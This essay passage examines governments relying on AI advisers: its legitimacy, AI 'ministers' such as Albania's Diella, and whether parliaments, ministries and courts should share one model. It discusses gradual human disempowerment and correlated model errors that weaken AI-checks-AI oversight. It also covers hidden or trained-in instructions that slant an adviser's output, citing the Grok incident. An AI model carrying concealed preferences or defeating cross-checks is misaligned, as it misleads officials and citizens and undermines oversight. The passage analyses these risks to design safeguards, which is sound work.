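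Written reasons may create the same false comfort. Erasmus University Rotterdam lists a 2026 study by Henning and Langenbach on how giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. That is a good argument for giving reasons, but a language model can write reasons that no official ever held.

Perceived fairness still matters, since people who think a procedure is fair may be more willing to accept an outcome they dislike. But a government should make the review real before measuring how people see it, because the easiest way to improve perceptions is to add a signature without changing the review.

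### Is government by AI advice legitimate?

Governing with algorithmic advice might not be legitimate even if the advice is accurate and citizens are satisfied. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that good results aren't enough, because people must also be able to take part in public decisions and understand the reasons for them. He used "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure how people make decisions, and worried that opaque systems would shut citizens out. He compared this with rule by experts, arguing that citizens who can't follow the experts' reasoning have good grounds to reject their authority, even if the experts decide better than everyone else.

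Danaher doubted that this problem has an easy solution. Refusing to use such systems would mean giving up their benefits, which may include fairer and more accurate decisions. Human review would work only if reviewers could follow the system's reasoning, which they can't do when the system is opaque.

However, governments were opaque before AI. The care worker would probably have struggled to learn how a human caseworker reached his decision, and he might not have known himself. Winter, writing about AI in courts, therefore compares human and artificial decision-making on equal treatment, transparency and judicial independence. Compared with a human official, an AI adviser could make government easier to understand if it applies a published rule and prints each step. Danaher's objection is strongest for discretionary questions, such as whether the care worker's hours were "exceptional", when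 neither she nor the official can find out what determined the answer.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could gradually lose control of government without anyone taking it from them. Elections would continue, and politicians would still sign the laws, but they might increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Citizens would find such a government harder to understand or criticise, and officials might need more AI to review the systems.

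Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve people partly because of elections and partly because states depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and follow orders. They point to states funded by oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens because they need less from them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, other states might need their citizens less too. Human officials can also refuse an order or bend a harsh rule, and a government that replaced them with AI would lose this check.

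This is a forecast, and some of its steps go far beyond advice. A ministry whose caseworkers use an AI adviser still employs caseworkers. Older tools have also had a modest measured influence. A risk score raised a Wisconsin judge's agreement with its recommendations by only about six percentage points. But one of the forecast's mechanisms could begin early, because employers have less reason to train people for a task they expect a machine to take over. A ministry that stops teaching new caseworkers to average earnings by hand will soon have nobody who can tell when the system does it wrongly.

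Aghion and Tirole's model shows how AI advice could also make government more accountable. A minister who can master only three files in ten leaves the other seven to her officials. If an AI adviser helped her understand six, she would leave them only four. Voters can remove the minister but not her officials, so this would shift power towards the person they can hold to account. Members of parliament could also use AI advice to check ministry claims that they now have to take on trust.

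Caputo notes that the US Congress relies on specialised agencies because it couldn't do their work and remain a representative assembly. American law allows this if Congress gives the agency a clear principle to follow, and requires explicit permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of major importance. He suggests similar limits on what people delegate to AI, and would reserve some decisions for humans. He was writing about the use of AI to regulate AI, but the limits also suit the housing-benefit case, where Parliament would choose the income threshold itself and its adviser would estimate the cost of each option.

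The argument from better information works only if officials become better informed. A minister who reads AI summaries of all ten files and approves what they recommend has moved power from her officials to the system. To check for this, the ministry could ask its caseworkers to decide 200 claims a year without the system. If they get as many right as in earlier years and can explain their decisions, the system has not weakened their ability to decide claims themselves. If their accuracy drops from 90% to 70%, they have become dependent on the system, even though they still sign every form.

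### AI systems with official titles

Some governments have given AI systems titles that suggest formal authority, but these systems seem to have less influence on decisions than unnamed programs whose recommendations caseworkers accept.

The best-known case is Albania's Diella, which began as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. Prime Minister Edi Rama made it minister of state for artificial intelligence in a cabinet that parliament approved in September 2025, and gave it a role in awarding government contracts. According to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), it has no staff or budget of its own, and the government never named a person legally responsible for its decisions. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who would be responsible.

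A year after Diella's appointment, its role in awarding contracts was still unclear. The head of the procurement agency said that the project was in development and that officials had only just finished its technical specifications. An Albanian digital expert described Diella to ABC Color as a standard electronic service with a human face and a name. Prosecutors are investigating managers of the state agency that built and runs Diella, on suspicion of rigging tenders for bribes. There is no sign that anyone used Diella for this, but the case shows that people who control a system could corrupt it even if the software has no interests of its own.

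24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reported that Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message in November 2026. Under this model, AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella would manage a virtual file on each company so that bidders no longer have to gather their papers, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. In Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, he promises that the process will be "manually auditable", so that losing bidders can check every page.

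These are plans, and most of the tasks are advisory. The risk analysis could still become decisive if officials exclude almost every company it flags. The SCHUFA ruling would not help such a company even if Albania applied it, because the GDPR protects people, not businesses.

In March 2023, Romania's Prime Minister Nicolae Ciucă introduced ION as an honorary adviser to the government. Its task was to collect what citizens wrote on social media and on its own website, and to summarise their opinions for ministers. ION had no power to make decisions. It could have influenced ministers through which opinions it reported, but there is little public evidence that it changed a decision.

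The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. According to the announcement, the system would analyse decisions and give technical advice, so ministers keep formal authority. The government doesn't appear to have published how often ministers follow the advice, and without that, outsiders can't tell whether the system is influential or mostly symbolic.

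A less famous Emirati project, the Regulatory Intelligence Office, may have more effect on the law. The cabinet approved the office in April 2025 to use AI to track how laws work in practice and suggest changes. The government expects this to speed up law-making by as much as 70%. That would leave officials less time to examine each proposal, unless they used some of the time saved to check it.

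## Should the branches share one system?

A government could go further than the United Arab Emirates and give its parliament and courts the same AI adviser as its cabinet. This would be cheap and give every branch equally good tools. But each branch needs to catch the others' mistakes, which is harder if they all take advice from one source.

### Shared, copied or independent

A shared system gives parliament, the ministry and the tribunal the same language model, standing instructions, document collection and log. With separate copies, all three use the same model, but each has its own instructions, collection and log. Independent systems come from different suppliers and run on different models.

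In the housing-benefit case, the ministry's search missed regulation 9, so the caseworker refused the care worker's claim. On a shared system, the tribunal's search would miss it too. A separate copy with its own search might find it. But if the model tends to misread "exceptional hours", every copy will make the same mistake, and only an independent system might avoid it. Search failures and misreadings were both common in Magesh and colleagues' test of legal research tools.

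| | Shared system | Separate copies | Independent systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest, with one contract and one set of tests | Somewhat higher | Highest, with three contracts and three sets of tests |
| Quality | The same for every branch | Same model, with searches suited to each branch's work | A branch with a small budget may get a worse tool |
| Confidentiality | Depends on one administrator's access settings | Good if each branch holds its own data | Good, but each supplier is another possible leak |
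| Checking another branch | Weak, because a second look tends to repeat the first | Catches errors in search and instructions, but not the model's own | Best, though different suppliers' models share many errors |

Keeping copies apart costs much less than building a new model. Ho and Martin report that South Korea's Supreme Court spent more than $7 million developing its own model for sentencing. Stanford University gives nearly 40,000 students and staff access to several companies' models through one platform. It made the platform by lightly modifying free software, and one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors run it. The models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month, or roughly a dollar or two per person. A court would need stricter security, and a judge working through long case files would use the models more heavily than most students do, but most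 court systems could afford even ten times that cost.

A shared system also makes leaks between branches more likely. If a judge saves a draft judgment in the common collection and someone sets the access rights wrongly, a search could show the draft to the ministry's lawyer in the same case. The ministry also has secrets, such as its lawyers' advice on which of its rules a court might strike down.

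### What a common cause of error costs

A correlated error is one that several users make because they rely on the same system, or on systems with the same weakness. Suppose the housing-benefit bill contains a legal flaw. Parliament's adviser checks the bill, the ministry's adviser checks it when officials write the rules, and the tribunal's adviser checks it during the first appeal. Each adviser misses 10% of such flaws. How often all three miss the same flaw depends on whether they miss it for the same reason.

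- Independent errors: 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.1%
- Half of each adviser's errors from a common cause: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ = about 5%

In the second calculation, the common cause, perhaps a misleading commentary that all the models learned from, makes all three advisers miss the same 5% of the flaws. Each adviser also independently misses 5.26% of the remaining flaws, which brings its total back to 10% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526).

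Out of 1,000 flaws, three independent advisers would let one through, and three advisers with the common cause would let through about 50. A shared system would let through 100 if it gave every branch the same answer. Improving the advisers one at a time would hardly help, because the same 50 flaws would get past all three even if the suppliers removed every error that isn't shared.

The common cause also makes a second opinion less useful. When parliament's adviser has missed a flaw, an independent adviser at the tribunal would catch it 90% of the time, but only 47% of the time with the common cause.

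Staff will catch some of the flaws that the advisers miss. If staff in each branch independently caught half of those flaws, about six of the 1,000 would survive with separate systems that share the common cause, and 12 or 13 with a single shared system. More will survive if staff check less carefully because the advice looks sound.

### How far different suppliers' errors coincide

Research on commercial models suggests that a common cause accounts for about half of all errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

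Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only slightly. With other factors held constant, models from the same company shared a wrong answer two to seven percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

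Systems sold under different brand names may run on the same model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A public body that buys a second system to be independent of the first should therefore require the supplier to disclose which model the system runs on.

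These models are now old, but newer tests have had similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, because weaker models that made the same mistake outvoted the best one.

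The Colombian results also suggest that a second opinion is better used to show officials where models disagree. The best model answered 9.5% of the questions wrong, but only 1.6% were answered wrong by all 15 models. So in about five out of six of the best model's errors, at least one other model had the right answer. A vote among the models would usually discard that answer, but an official who saw the disagreement could look up the law.

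The overlap in forecasts seems to be larger still. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The comparison with humans is also rough, because those figures come from a different study. Still, a parliament that uses three models to estimate what the income limit will cost shouldn't treat their agreement as three pieces of evidence.

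Asking one model repeatedly is even less useful. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities. Combining 30 answers typically reduced the error by only 1% to 2%. Unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by 57% to 85%. The study also supports using different models. Across four data sets, the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 when they came from different models.

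When models share errors, one office after another can misjudge the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. Random ranking would have left only 0.3% without one. Every employer had the same vacancy, so some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for it. But if the ministry's model classifies a care worker's hours as ordinary, a model used on appeal could do the same.

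### Choosing a model to cross-check another

The best model for checking an adviser may not be the most accurate one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. For pairs of leading models from different companies, the average error correlation was 0.42, close to the 0.47 implied by the common-cause example. For pairs of a leading model and an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the average was 0.07.

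Suppose these correlations also hold for the ministry's yes-or-no questions about benefit claims, and its adviser gets 100 of 1,000 wrong. The ministry could check its answers against another leading model that is wrong just as often, or an open-weight model that is wrong twice as often.

| Second model | Adviser's errors it disputes | Correct answers it disputes | Disagreements for staff to resolve |
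|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model, wrong on 10% | 52 of 100 | 52 of 900 | 104 |
| Open-weight model, wrong on 20% | 72 of 100 | 172 of 900 | 244 |

The weaker model exposes 20 more errors, but staff have to resolve 140 more disagreements. The extra work could be worthwhile for recommended refusals, where a mistake can lead to someone losing their home, but probably not for background briefings. The real numbers will differ, since choosing the better of two answers is a different task from deciding a claim. The ministry should therefore run candidate models on its own test questions and count how often each one gives a different answer when its adviser is wrong.

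It also shouldn't let the second model grade the first without human checks. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Using different suppliers protects less against honest mistakes than against other problems, such as a company withdrawing its model or an employee tampering with it. In those cases another company's model will probably still work normally, so a second supplier can be worth paying for even if both models misread the same regulations.

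### Who controls the system

Whoever runs an AI adviser can influence every branch that uses it, often without anyone noticing, by changing its standing instructions. The model receives this text before each question, and users normally can't see it. Suppose the ministry runs the tribunal's system and adds the line "Treat the three-month average as the general rule and read exceptions narrowly." An official might do this in good faith, to make caseworkers' decisions more consistent. But the ministry is a party to the appeals the tribunal hears, so it would in effect have privately told the judge's adviser how to read the rule.

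An executive that supplies the other branches' tools can approve updates, read the logs and switch the system off, unless a law or contract takes these powers away. An update can change the advice on thousands of pending cases overnight. The logs can reveal what a judge or an opposition member is thinking. Switching the system off can leave a parliamentary inquiry without its research tool in the week of a hearing.

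England and Wales are one example of how such powers can end up divided. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (October 2026) says that any use of AI by judges must safeguard judicial independence. A steering group that includes the lead judge for AI considers new products and pilots, and is the "sole route for oversight" of these tools, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). However, senior judges work on adoption with the Ministry of Justice and its courts service. Judges and the ministry's civil servants also have secure versions of Microsoft Copilot, according to a written answer to Parliament in Parallel Parliament's *Courts*.

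The ministry is often a party in court, for example when a prisoner challenges how a prison treated him. There is no sign that the ministry can read judges' prompts or influence their version of Copilot. The steering group gives judges a say over which tools they adopt. But if Microsoft changed the model behind Copilot, the advice given to both the judge and the ministry could change at the same time.

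Natalie Byrom argues in *Delegated by default?*, a report for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, that private suppliers have gained this kind of power without anyone deciding to give it to them. *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"* (Hilborne, 2026) describes her argument. Earlier reforms of the English courts deliberately favoured technology that the public sector built and owned. Tight budgets, the disappointing results of a £1 billion digital reform programme and rapid progress in generative AI then pushed the government and the courts service towards private providers. Byrom, a former technology adviser to the courts service, calls this "delegation by default" and considers the existing protections wholly inadequate.

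Much of Byrom's report is about services for separating couples, not advice to judges, but it also criticises how family judges came to use Copilot. Those uses emerged piecemeal through guidance, policy documents and speeches. Yet Microsoft says that people should not use Copilot "in ways that could affect an individual's legal status or rights", and most of a judge's work could affect them. A court that uses a product outside its supplier's terms may have little recourse if the product fails. According to ExChange Wales' *Delegated By Default?*, Byrom recommends better governance, transparency and consumer protection.

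It is also hard to judge how much this dependence harms the public. A separate July 2026 report found that AI deployment across the UK justice system was "materially outpacing" independent evidence about its effects, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*.

A supplier could even treat officials differently from other customers. Ho and Martin recall that Uber identified police regulators and showed them a simulated version of its app, in which the cars never arrived. An AI company that expects lawsuits could give judges a version of its product that behaves better than the one at issue in court. Ho and Martin want contracts to limit how far a supplier can adapt its product to judges. Courts could check compliance by asking the model the same questions through an ordinary account.

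### Neutrality rules and hidden instructions

Governments can also use their buying power to shape how models answer. Executive Order 14319, signed by President Trump in July 2025, requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that must not distort answers. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Developers can meet the requirement to be transparent about such judgments by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions.

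The order responds to a real problem, since both Republicans and Democrats in Westwood and colleagues' study thought that most models leaned left. Disclosing the instructions also helps anyone who wants to check for slant. But the order lets the executive decide whether a model is neutral, and a company that depends on federal contracts has a reason to please the executive. The order doesn't bind Congress or the courts, but if they buy the same model, its developer may have tuned it to the president's idea of neutrality.

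Instructions can also favour a particular person. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. Musk was working for Trump's administration at the time. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. In May, after another unauthorised change, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions.

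An instruction like that would be harder to notice in an AI adviser. A committee clerk who asked for criticism of a minister's housing policy would get an accurate summary with real sources, but without the most damaging evidence. If all three branches used the same system, nobody would have another summary to compare it with. A developer could also train such a preference into the model, which would leave no instruction to find.

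### The case for sharing

The best reason for the branches to share a system is that overseers often can't understand what they oversee. Caputo quotes what Justice John Paul Stevens said as the Supreme Court deliberated on *Chevron*, a case that involved technical questions about emissions: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo argues that AI could reduce the need for such deference by making it much easier for courts and legislatures to examine a large record. A judge could ask which assumptions an air-quality rule depends on, where the evidence for each one is, and which objections the agency never answered.

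Sharing a system would also help the branches argue from the same facts. If parliament's system estimates that 37,500 households will lose a benefit and the ministry's system estimates 60,000, the branches may argue over the numbers before they discuss the policy. And if each branch buys its own system, the richest branch, usually the executive, will tend to have the best one.

However, these arguments mostly support sharing data and capability, not one system. The branches can share official statistics, statutes and published calculations while each keeps its own adviser. Caputo's overseers need tools as good as the agency's, but if they use the agency's own system, they may repeat its mistakes. If the ministry's summary of the consultation omitted the tenants' charity's data on shift workers, for example, the same system could well tell a committee that the ministry had overlooked nothing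 important.

A shared system would also need somebody to run it, and an independent agency seems the obvious choice. The agency's independence would be hard to guarantee in the United States, because in *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026) the Supreme Court overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president.

Giving each branch its own copy of a good model is probably the best default. The branches get the same capability at a modest extra cost, and a ministry can't access a tribunal's instructions or logs. Where one branch reviews another, as when a court hears a challenge to a ministry's rule, the reviewer should also consult a different model. In a small country, the branches might reasonably share one system for tasks such as transcribing debates, where mistakes are easy to spot and no branch is judging another.

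### Safeguards

Each branch should write and publish its own standing instructions. An auditor who answers to that branch should be able to read the live version at any time to check that it matches the published text. The auditor should also test for preferences that don't appear in the instructions, for example by attributing the same 500 proposals first to the minister and then to the opposition leader and comparing the advice. Such a test could still miss a preference that appears only in rare circumstances.

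The supplier should give notice before it changes the model, so each branch can run its own test questions first. If the ministry's system changes, Caputo's trigger for material model changes could also require a public notice. The branches could also update at different times. If the ministry switched to a new version in March and the tribunal in June, a fault in the new version would show up as a sudden rise in disagreements between their systems.

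The branches can share a searchable collection of public documents such as statutes. Each branch should keep its confidential files, prompts and logs in a separate store, encrypted with keys that only it holds. Besides banning the supplier from keeping prompts or training on them, each branch's contract should limit which of the supplier's employees can see them. Ho and Martin also want suppliers to report security incidents and not profile users. The branches can negotiate a joint price but sign separate contracts, so that a ministry can't cancel a tribunal's contract.

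When two models give different answers, the official should see both answers with their sources and resolve the question herself. Agreement between the models should not count as proof, and the screen should not show it as a higher confidence score.

Each branch should be able to switch off its own system but not another's. This power is of little use if the branch can't work without the system, so each branch should keep a second model ready and use that model for some of its work every month.
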